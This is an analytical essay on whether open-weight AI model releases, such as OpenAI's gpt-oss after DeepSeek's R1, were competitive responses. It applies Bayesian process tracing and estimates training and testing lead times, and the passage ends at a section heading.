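# Inferring competitive response from the timing of open-weight AI releases

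## Open-weight releases and the claim that one answers another

AI developers distribute their language models mainly by running them on their own computers and charging for use, or by publishing them as files that anyone can download. When one company publishes a model and a competitor does the same some months later, reporters and analysts often conclude that the second company was answering the first. In the best-known case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published two models called gpt-oss that August. Establishing whether OpenAI was answering DeepSeek is harder than the order of the dates suggests, partly because the people who say it was do not all mean the same thing.

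### Publishing weights and selling access

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. After that they stay fixed, and a comparatively short program combines them with a user's words to produce a reply. The weights hold almost everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics chip. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a decent laptop has.

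An *open-weight release* is the publication of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. "Open source" normally implies more than this. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Journalists and executives still tend to call all of these releases "open source".

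A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' own software send requests and receive replies. A company can also publish the weights and sell access at the same time. DeepSeek (2025) offered R1 through a paid API on the day it published the weights, at $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill). OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models but left hosting to outside firms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and did not offer the models through its own API at launch.

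The two arrangements differ in who controls where a model runs and who can switch it off. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights a week later, other organisations could run K3 on their own machines and were no longer limited by Moonshot's shortage. Anthropic disabled its two most advanced closed models for every user after a US export-control order of 12 June 2026, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). No developer could do that with weights it had already published. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a copy down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has downloaded the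 file can keep it and post it elsewhere.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work, that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Users gain wider access, more room to customise, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. The developer loses the ability to withdraw the model and to monitor how people use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that releasing the weights is irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

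A developer that is unsure whether to release a model's weights can wait another month and still publish them, so waiting always keeps both options open. When a company that has held back for years suddenly publishes, a rival's recent release is usually the most visible possible reason, but it may not be the actual one.

### The sequence from R1 to gpt-oss

| Date | Event | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|
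| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 0 |
| 31 January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes on Reddit that the company needs a different open source strategy | 11 |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will publish an open-weight language model "in the coming months" | 70 |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 197 |

Sources disagree on the second date. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), an agency report of 1 February, dates the Reddit session to Friday, 31 January, and Willison (2025) records the wording of the remark, which answered a question about releasing model weights. But Gordon, in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, dates the "wrong side of history" remark to March. That error is large enough to undermine an argument from timing, because it would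 place a comment made eleven days after R1 alongside the official announcement.

OpenAI had published no language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019, but its tone changed within two weeks of R1's release. People understandably concluded that its later open-weight release, gpt-oss, was a response to R1. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called gpt-oss "clearly a strategic response" to growing open-source competition, but also reported that OpenAI described it as a proactive effort to provide what users want. Gordon went further and suggested that American AI was now following China.

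The same inference was still common in 2026. When Alibaba previewed its Qwen3.8 model and promised to publish the weights, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) placed it "hot on" the heels of Kimi K3. In August the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a start-up's model-building technology to produce an open-weight competitor to the Chinese models. An analyst interviewed in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026) called this an adjustment under competitive pressure, but also pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips the more widely models spread, which would be a reason to publish regardless of what the Chinese developers did. In early October several Western firms released open models within about a week, and *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) described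 these releases as a race. They were so close together that it is not obvious which firms would have been responding to which.

### Why it matters whether releases trigger releases

If one release triggers others, a developer's decision to publish affects more than its own model. Suppose that each release causes an average of *r* further releases that would not otherwise have happened, and that *r* is below 1. A single publication then leads to an average of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) releases, including itself. If *r* were one half, for illustration, the total would be two, and a developer that held its model back would prevent its own release and, on average, one other. If releases merely coincide, *r* is zero, so holding a model back prevents only that release and rivals proceed as planned.

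Many arguments about open weights depend on *r* without mentioning it. A company that defends publication by saying its rivals will publish anyway assumes that *r* is close to zero, at least for its own releases. Someone who hopes that one release will make the rest of the industry more open assumes the opposite, so the two can't both be right about the same release.

One way to judge an open-weight release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions over successive releases can compound into a large total even if each looks acceptable by itself. This can happen without rivalry between developers, because each published model raises the baseline against which the next developer measures the added risk of its own.

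OpenAI's published safety case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on rivals' earlier releases. The company ran its biological-risk evaluations on other developers' open models and found that, on most of the evaluations, at least one existing model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The comparable models included a later version of R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance what open models could do in biology. It might have released gpt-oss even without those earlier models, since it had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for harmful uses, as an attacker might, and found that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability.

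### What counts as a competitive response

A *competitive response* is defined counterfactually, as a release decision that a developer would not have made, or would have made in a different form or at a different time, without a rival's release.

This definition does not depend on motive. If OpenAI had wanted to publish for years, and the existence of comparable open models finally persuaded its safety reviewers, gpt-oss would count as a response even if nobody at the company wanted to compete. Conversely, even if OpenAI's executives had discussed DeepSeek every morning, gpt-oss would not count as a response if the same models would have appeared on the same day anyway. The definition also makes the two descriptions that Goldman set side by side mostly compatible. OpenAI may well have been giving users what they wanted, and users may have wanted it because they had seen from R1 what a free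 model could do.

A claim that a release answered DeepSeek also has to specify which feature of R1 it answered, because a response to R1's price is different from a response to its openness. R1 arrived with strong results, a low price, a permissive licence and downloadable weights, all on the same day. If DeepSeek had sold the same model at the same price but kept the weights private, OpenAI might have cut its prices and released no weights.

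DeepSeek was not the only open competitor. Goldman's sentence concerns open-source competition in general, and she lists Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi alongside R1. When OpenAI announced its plan in March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first 'open-weights' model since 2019* (2025) described pressure from numerous rivals and predicted that the new model would compete with Llama. If Llama and Qwen would have been enough to push OpenAI into publishing, then gpt-oss was not a response to R1 by the definition, because removing R1 alone would change nothing. It may still have been a response to open competitors taken together. A claim that gpt-oss was a response therefore needs to specify which release or group of releases it would remove.

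### The parts of a release decision

The other half of the sentence, "OpenAI responded", is just as vague. A developer considering a release has to make at least six decisions: whether to publish at all, when, which model, under what licence, at what price, and how to announce it. A rival's release can change any of these without changing the others.

Most people who call one open-weight release an answer to another have in mind the decision to publish at all, which was the large change for OpenAI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in July 2025 that a leading company has every reason to sell access at a premium, while followers publish their models to show how advanced they are. If so, a strong free model could plausibly push a leader to publish by reducing the lead it charges for. Gordon reported Toner's argument and interpreted gpt-oss in roughly the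 same way.

The choice of model complicates this reading. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports benchmarks on which the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller commercial reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering). Two days later OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, and kept it closed, so the model it gave away was less capable than the best one it sold. Altman had said by 31 March that the open model would be able to reason, but according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, he added that there were still decisions to make. R1 could therefore have influenced the model's specification even if OpenAI had already decided to release one.

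The timing of a release can also have a different cause from the decision to publish. OpenAI postponed its release twice before publishing on 5 August. A company may decide to publish because of a rival but let its own testing set the date, or it may respond to a rival by rushing out a model it already planned to publish.

The licence and the price are weaker evidence that one release answered the other. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification, and DeepSeek had chosen the similarly permissive MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that a developer might pick without considering a competitor's choice. Both models were free to download, as open-weight models usually are. Price matters more as an alternative to an open release, because OpenAI could have responded to R1's API rates by making a closed model cheaper.

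The case that OpenAI was responding to competitors is easiest to make from its announcement. The launch post stressed that the models were "created in the US" and would help spread "democratic AI rails", and Altman spoke of an American open AI stack based on democratic values. This language seems to allude to Chinese competitors. OpenAI also declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Qwen's models on its launch benchmarks, Goldman noted, although it had tested rival open models for biological risk. But the wording of an announcement is the easiest part of a release to change, since a communications team can rewrite a launch post the night before, months after the company has committed to the model and its funding. An allusion to China in August is therefore decent evidence of how OpenAI framed the release, but rather poor evidence of why it began the project.

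So R1 could have shaped how OpenAI presented gpt-oss without setting its release date, which would still leave open whether OpenAI would have published any weights in 2025 without R1. The same distinction applies to Alibaba in 2026, over a much shorter interval. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, and by 29 July Xinhua was describing Alibaba's preview as close behind. Alibaba can hardly have conceived and trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in twelve days. If it was responding to K3 at all, it did so through the timing of the preview or the promise to publish the weights.

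## Setting out the rival explanations and what each predicts

Even when a claim specifies the rival and the part of the decision it affected, other explanations remain possible. OpenAI may have planned to publish anyway, or OpenAI and DeepSeek may both have been reacting to something else, and in either case gpt-oss would still have come out 197 days after R1. Testing the claim requires working out what each explanation predicts and looking for evidence where those predictions differ. Much of the evidence people cite is about equally likely under all of the explanations.

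### Six explanations for the same two dates

Six explanations cover most cases in which two developers publish weights within months of each other. The table lists the evidence each one predicts.

| Explanation | Dates | Documents | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: the developer decides to publish because the rival did | The decision comes after the rival's release | No plan for an open release beforehand; discussion of the rival afterwards | Those who compete most directly with the rival also change course |
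| Earlier plan brought forward | Work starts before the rival's release, and publication beats the original target | An older plan with a later date, then a revision | Those with a model nearly ready also hurry |
| Earlier plan held back | Publication misses a target that predates the rival's release | An older plan with an earlier date; extra training, or new tests against the rival's model | Others due to publish in the same weeks also slip |
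| Anticipatory release | Publication comes shortly before the rival's | Forecasts or rumours of the rival's launch | Several publish just ahead of a launch they expect |
| Common cause | Some developers move before the rival's release, others after | A policy, a cost or customer demand as the stated reason | Those with no reason to fear the rival move as well |
| Coincidence | The gap is no shorter than usual | A plan that continues unchanged past the rival's release | No pattern |

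If a developer had already planned a release and brought it forward because a rival published, only the timing was a response. This case and a full response differ almost entirely in what existed before the rival published. Afterwards, both involve meetings about the rival, hurried work and a launch, so records from that period alone won't distinguish them.

Delaying a planned release because of a rival's is also a competitive response, but it is easy to miss because it lengthens the gap between the two releases. A developer whose model would score below a free rival on every benchmark has a good reason to train it for another month.

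When a developer releases a model to pre-empt a rival's, the response comes out before the release it responds to. OpenAI announced its open-weight model, gpt-oss, 127 days before publishing it. Any developer that released weights in between had notice and may have wanted to release first. Someone working only from release dates might conclude that OpenAI was responding to those models, because gpt-oss came out after them.

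A common cause can be hard to distinguish from a response, even in principle. If cheaper training made R1 possible and also made an open model affordable for OpenAI, the two releases share a cause. But if OpenAI learned how cheap training had become only because of R1, its release was a response to R1. Coincidence is a simpler explanation. Two companies can follow separate schedules, each for its own good reasons, and happen to finish in the same season.

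### When more than one explanation is true

These explanations can all be true if they concern different parts of the decision. A developer might bring a planned release forward because of one rival and later delay it because of another, while falling costs push the whole industry towards publishing. The difficulty arises when two causes affect the same part, such as whether to publish at all.

Researchers in process tracing, the study of causes within single cases, differ on whether rival explanations should be mutually exclusive. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) treated them as exclusive, but in a 2019 addendum Collier endorsed Sherry Zaks's argument that they can also be compatible. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) prefer to rewrite the explanations until only one can be true. Their example is a president who abandons the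 protectionist policies he campaigned on, and who may have done so to serve voters' interests, to enrich himself, or both. They divide these possibilities into five hypotheses, ranging from mostly the first motive to mostly the second.

Exclusive explanations can still share causes, as Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, points out. An engine may fail because of a fouled spark plug, a clogged fuel line or a partial fault in both, and these count as different explanations because a mechanic would have to fix different things. The same approach works for R1 and one other possible cause, say a change in government policy. As long as neither of them made OpenAI less willing to publish, there are exactly five cases:

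| Case | Release without R1? | Release without the policy change? | Release without either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only R1 was enough by itself | No | Yes | No |
| Only the policy change was enough by itself | Yes | No | No |
| The release needed both | No | No | No |
| Either was enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither mattered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the first answer is "no", OpenAI was responding to R1. This is true even if the release needed both causes, though it was then just as much a response to the policy change. In that case, it makes no sense to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%, because removing either cause would have prevented the whole release.

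Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when either of two causes would have been enough. If R1 and the policy change were two such causes, removing just one would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing, which is also true if neither mattered. The two cases differ only when both causes are removed, which would have stopped publication in the first case but not in the second. So someone who asks whether OpenAI would have published without R1 can get a truthful "yes" and wrongly conclude that R1 was irrelevant.

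Overdetermination also limits what a document can prove. An executive might sincerely write that the company is publishing because of R1, when a policy change would have led it to the same decision later. That memo is good evidence of motive but poor evidence that the company would otherwise have kept its weights private. It may still be good evidence about timing, since R1 can explain why the release came in August if the policy change alone would have produced one in December.

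### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a finding should change one's confidence in an explanation. For a response *R*, an alternative *N* and a piece of evidence *E*, its odds form is:

P(*R* | *E*) / P(*N* | *E*) = P(*R*) / P(*N*) × P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | *N*)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*E* | *R*) is the probability of finding the evidence if the release was a response. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

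Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would publish within 200 days of its rival with probability 0.8 if it was responding and 0.6 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. Suppose also that an investigator would find a dated internal document giving the rival's release as the reason with probability 0.3 if the developer was responding and 0.02 otherwise. That ratio is 15. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer was responding should move to 57% after learning the timing, but to 94% after learning of the document. Someone who starts at 20% should move to 25% or 79%. It would take about ten independent clues as strong as the timing to match the document.

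Timing is weak evidence of a competitive response because busy developers often publish within 200 days of a rival whatever their reasons. Past releases give some idea of how often. Choosing the window after seeing the gap can weaken the evidence further. gpt-oss came out 197 days after R1, and an analyst who chooses 200 days after seeing that figure would presumably have chosen 250 if the gap had been 240. The release would then fall inside the window under every explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

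Fairfield and Charman express likelihood ratios in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is roughly the smallest change in belief that people can reliably quantify, and they suggest 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as the mark of decisive evidence. On this scale the timing is worth about 1.2 decibels, barely above the smallest change people can quantify, and the document is worth about 12, still well short of decisive.

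The 0.6 in the example depends on an "otherwise" that lumps together several quite different explanations. Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing specific rivals, and their main case, a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy for the rich, illustrates why. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government informants told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judge this evidence to be worth 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the agreement, since those institutions had also existed during the failed attempts. They give it only 3 decibels, a likelihood ratio of about 2, against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005.

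OpenAI's history is similar. Between GPT-2 and R1, it went at least nine consecutive 200-day windows without releasing an open-weight language model, so a release in the window after R1 would be a surprising coincidence. If the probability of that release was 0.1 under coincidence and 0.7 under a common cause that arose around the same time, and the common cause was five times as credible beforehand, the average is 0.6, as in the example. But the ratio in favour of a response is 8 against coincidence and only about 1.1 against the common cause. A sudden change of habit is therefore decent evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but almost no evidence that DeepSeek caused the change.

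### Evidence that repeats itself

Because likelihood ratios multiply, it is tempting to pile up weak clues until the total looks strong. The multiplication works only if each new ratio allows for the evidence already in hand. For two pieces of evidence, the correct expression is:

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *R*) = P(*E*₁ | *R*) × P(*E*₂ | *R* and *E*₁)

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given both a response and the first piece. Suppose five news articles attribute gpt-oss to pressure from DeepSeek, and one such article alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying all five ratios gives 243, which raises a probability of 50% to more than 99%. But if all five reporters relied on the same remark by Altman, anyone who had read the first article would expect the other four, whatever OpenAI's real reasons were. Each of those four then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio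 is 3 and the probability is 75%.

Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that entering the same fact twice does no harm if the calculation is done properly, because "X and X" is logically the same as X. The error comes from treating copies as separate facts. In the Chilean case, they weighed the former president's account of the reform and a finance ministry official's as one piece of evidence, because the two would have talked and shared an analysis whichever explanation was true.

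The August release adds almost no evidence that OpenAI was reacting to R1 beyond what the March announcement already provides, because once OpenAI had made the announcement, a release by August was likely under every explanation. The announcement adds more to Altman's Reddit remark, because a chief executive can talk about changing strategy and then not do it.

### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

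Process tracers often sort evidence without using numbers. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test for doing this. Collier presents a version adapted from Bennett that classifies each test by whether passing it is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation.

- A **straw-in-the-wind** test is neither. Passing it makes the explanation a little more plausible, and failing it makes the explanation a little less so.
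- A **hoop** test is necessary but not sufficient. An explanation that fails is out, while one that passes merely stays in contention.
- A **smoking-gun** test is sufficient but not necessary. Passing confirms the explanation, but failing does only modest damage, since plenty of guilty people are never caught holding the gun.
- A **doubly decisive** test is both, so it confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single pieces of evidence this good are rare in social science, and researchers usually have to combine several tests to get the same effect.

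Each test has a different pair of likelihood ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for looking and not finding it. The probabilities below are again illustrative, and they concern whether the decision to publish was a competitive response.

| Test | Finding | Probability if a response | Probability otherwise | Ratio if found | Ratio if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | Release within 200 days | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
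| Hoop | Decision to publish comes after the rival's release | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | Internal document gives the rival's release as the reason | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes show that the decision turned on the rival's release | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

Evidence that OpenAI had firmly decided before 20 January 2025 to release gpt-oss would come close to ruling out R1's release as the trigger, though R1 could still have moved the date. Failing to find a memo about DeepSeek is weak evidence against a response, because companies rarely let such documents out. An outsider who starts from even odds and finds no memo should lower the probability of a response only to about 42%. If a court forced OpenAI to hand over everything, and a real response would leave a findable memo nine times in ten, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about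 0.1, and the search would be close to doubly decisive.

The kind of test a piece of evidence provides also depends on what the investigator already believes. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If the investigator thinks it extraordinary for a trainer to carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse, but if the investigator thinks it only somewhat odd, it is a straw in the wind. For this reason, Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly.

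Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories. They argue that evidence confirms an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, and that named tests encourage researchers to think in terms of passing and failing. They point to Bennett's illustration of a smoking gun, which uses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. The ratio is only 4, or about 6 decibels, which they consider too weak to deserve the name. Their objection seems right for weighing evidence one already has. The names are still useful for deciding where to look next, since a hoop test is an easy way to eliminate an explanation and a smoking gun may take years to find.

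### Where the probabilities come from

The most obvious objection to this approach is that nobody measured the 0.3 or the 0.02 in the example. Fairfield and Charman concede much of this, acknowledging that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and archives into probabilities, that quantification may disguise vague judgements with false precision, and that using a range of values moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. The method is also laborious. Their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than the original article, which covered three other cases as well. Zaks (2020) is harsher in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluding that Bayesian process tracing as it stands "introduces more bias than it corrects for", although she considers it a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence.

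The usual reply is that the judgements are unavoidable and that writing them down at least lets readers see them, an argument Bennett credits to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. Anyone who says that gpt-oss was "clearly" a response to competition has already decided how likely the evidence would have been if it were not, but readers can't dispute a figure they can't see. In the same symposium as Bennett, the political scientist Alan Jacobs accepts that likelihoods in social science will always be largely subjective, and that stating them does not guarantee a correct or agreed answer. He still favours stating them because critics can then see which premises produced the conclusion.

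Suppose two analysts disagree about the internal document. One thinks a company that was not responding would produce it with probability 0.02. The other remembers how much everyone in the industry talked about DeepSeek in early 2025, suspects that staff cited it to justify projects they already wanted, and puts the probability at 0.1. The second estimate lowers the likelihood ratio from 15 to 3 and, starting from even odds, lowers the probability that the company was responding from 94% to 75%. The analysts now know they disagree about how likely the document would be without a response, and they could make progress by checking how often the company's memos gave DeepSeek as the reason for decisions it had already made.

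This works less well when the evidence points in different directions. Small changes to the numbers can then reverse the result, as Fairfield and Charman admit, and a calculation may reflect little more than its author's guesses. The conclusion that timing is weak evidence depends less on the exact numbers. For a release within 200 days to count as heavily as the document in the original example, the probability of such a release without a response would have to be below 0.07, even if a responding developer were certain to meet the deadline. A probability that low is hard to believe for a company like Alibaba, which publishes weights regularly. It is easier to believe for OpenAI, but only if nothing else around the beginning of 2025 had made an open release more attractive.

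## Working back from the release date through training and safety testing

Developers announce when they release a model, but rarely when they started building it. For *Certificates without Electrons*, a study of how AI affects the American power grid, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) searched press releases and news articles for training dates. They found verified training information for only four models, so they relied mainly on release dates.

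Anyone asking whether one release was a response to another has to estimate when the developer decided to make the later release. A release's *lead time* runs from that decision to publication and includes training, safety testing and launch preparation. Subtracting the lead time from the release date gives a rough date for the decision, which can then be compared with the date of the rival's release.

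### The feasibility test

Outsiders rarely know the true lead time, so the test uses the shortest credible one. If that is longer than the gap between the two releases, the rival's release came too late to have caused the project, though it may still have changed the project's release date or presentation.

Using a typical lead time would rule out too many possible responses. Suppose a developer normally takes nine months to prepare a release but could do it in four if it hurried. If its release comes six months after a rival's, the nine-month figure rules out a response, even though a company alarmed by a rival is likely to hurry.

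The gap should start when the developer learned about the rival's model, which may be before publication if there was a preview or a leak. The lead time depends on whether the decision in question is to train a model or to release its weights. A company that trains a model to sell and later decides to give it away has to repeat some of the testing but not the training. If OpenAI had finished training gpt-oss before R1 came out on 20 January 2025, R1 could still have prompted OpenAI to release the model, but not to train it.

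Passing the test shows only that a response was possible, so it is weak evidence that the developer was responding, as is a short gap between releases.

### How long each stage takes

Developers begin work on a model by preparing data. They collect text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and decide how much of each kind of text to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of this process, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code as well as its weights. The team gathered 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. Its published timeline starts only after this work. A developer with earlier models can skip some of the preparation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss when it reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous chemical, biological,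 radiological and nuclear material.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across all of this text. Developers can avoid most of this stage by starting from an existing model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) describes a model for Indian languages that its developers made by continuing the pretraining of an earlier model. The recorded stages behind the released version took about 53,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour), and continued pretraining used about two thirds of that time. A cluster of 1,000 of these chips could complete all the recorded stages in a little over two days.

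Training from scratch takes much longer. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, as Ettinger and colleagues report:

| Stage | Work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, on 512 chips and then on 1,024 | 44.5 days |
| Midtraining | Two parallel runs on selected data, then merging and evaluation | 1.5 days |
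| Long-context extension | One run on 1,024 chips, then merging and evaluation | 1 day |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, each run several times | 9 days |

These times include restarts after crashes but not the research that produced the recipe, so they are a reasonable guide to *L* for a developer that already knows how to build the model it wants.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and, in recent models, reasons before answering. Its length is flexible. After the 56 days, the Olmo team ran more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1. A developer can also stop early to meet a release date, or continue for another month because a rival's model scores higher.

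Developers of newer models often disclose how much work they did but not how long it took. Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. Raschka places this data at the start of post-training, before a reinforcement-learning stage with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026, so the work from the start of post-training to launch took less than six months, though pretraining could have begun well before.

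Safety evaluation takes extra work when a developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. To simulate such an attack on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and teaching it skills useful in biology or hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company also fine-tuned Inkling adversarially and that outside organisations tested the model for dangerous knowledge, sabotage and scheming. Developers rarely publish how long such tests take.

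Outside review can add to the work. The evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang sent OpenAI 22 recommendations on its fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, adding training data, running new analyses and introducing another evaluation. It had given the reviewers an early draft of its paper, so the review could overlap with the testing.

Launch engineering covers file formats, documentation and getting other organisations' software to run the model. Four software libraries supported Inkling on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, and users could choose between full-precision and compressed weights. Engineers can do much of this while testing continues, because it depends far more on the model's architecture than on the final values of its weights.

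Since stages overlap, adding up their durations overstates the lead time, which depends on the longest chain of stages that have to wait for one another. If testing takes 40 days and launch engineering takes 30, and both can start when post-training ends, together they add 40 days. A developer can also split a launch to avoid waiting. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines published its large model while still testing a smaller version, Inkling-Small, whose weights it promised to release later.

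### Converting gpt-oss's computing time into days

OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. The number of days is this figure divided by the number of chips and then by 24. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips it used, but the calculation is easy to do for several cluster sizes:

| H100 chips | Days of training | Days left out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.5 | 109.5 |
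| 5,000 | 17.5 | 179.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.75 | 188.25 |

The last column assumes that OpenAI started on the day DeepSeek published R1. Finishing the run within the 197 days between the two releases would have required about 444 chips, and the Allen Institute had more than twice as many for Olmo 3. OpenAI could therefore have trained gpt-oss-120b from scratch after seeing R1, with months left for everything else.

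The 2.1 million hours may not cover all the computation behind the release. OpenAI gives the figure when describing pretraining but doesn't say whether it includes post-training. The smaller gpt-oss model took additional hours, equal to slightly more than a tenth of that figure. The total in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches, machine translation of training data, and ablations (runs in which researchers remove one ingredient to see whether it mattered). OpenAI's figure might well leave out similar work.

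If the true total were three times as large, at 6.3 million hours, a cluster of 5,000 chips would need 52.5 days, which still fits easily, but a cluster of 1,000 would need 262.5 days, which is too long. The conclusion holds unless OpenAI both left a great many hours out of its total and used an unusually small cluster for a company of its size.

GPU-hours also leave out the days when people were cleaning data, comparing test results or waiting for approval. The calculation gives the length of the run but not its dates, so OpenAI could have done 17.5 days of training in October 2024 or in May 2025.

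### Why the knowledge cutoff does not date the training

OpenAI gives June 2024 as gpt-oss's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI trained the model in mid-2024, more than six months before R1, and that it can't have been responding to DeepSeek. But other OpenAI models show how loosely a cutoff is tied to a release. The cutoffs below, other than gpt-oss's, come from the company's developer documentation:

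| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-4.5 | October 2023 | February 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| o3 and o4-mini | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| gpt-oss | June 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 have the same cutoff, although OpenAI released them nine months apart. The table gives only release dates, so it can't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 later; OpenAI might have finished the model early and held it back. But a developer can also collect a large dataset once and use it for several models over the following year, since preparing fresh data takes time and money, and a reasoning model can be good at mathematics without recent news in its training data.

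A training data cutoff shows only the earliest date that data collection could have finished. OpenAI can't have finished collecting gpt-oss's data before June 2024, but it could have started pretraining that summer or in spring 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. A June 2024 cutoff is about as likely in either case, so it barely changes the odds that R1 prompted the project.

An ingredient with a known date can help date a later stage more precisely, as Kimi K2.5's data does for Inkling's post-training. For gpt-oss, the rival models that OpenAI added to its safety comparisons partway through testing are more useful than the cutoff. The post-training method is less useful because it fits more than one explanation. OpenAI used techniques similar to those behind o3, which it had previewed in December 2024, a month before R1. Having these techniques ready would have made a quick response easier,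 but OpenAI could also have used them in a project that was already under way.

### Testing became shorter, then longer

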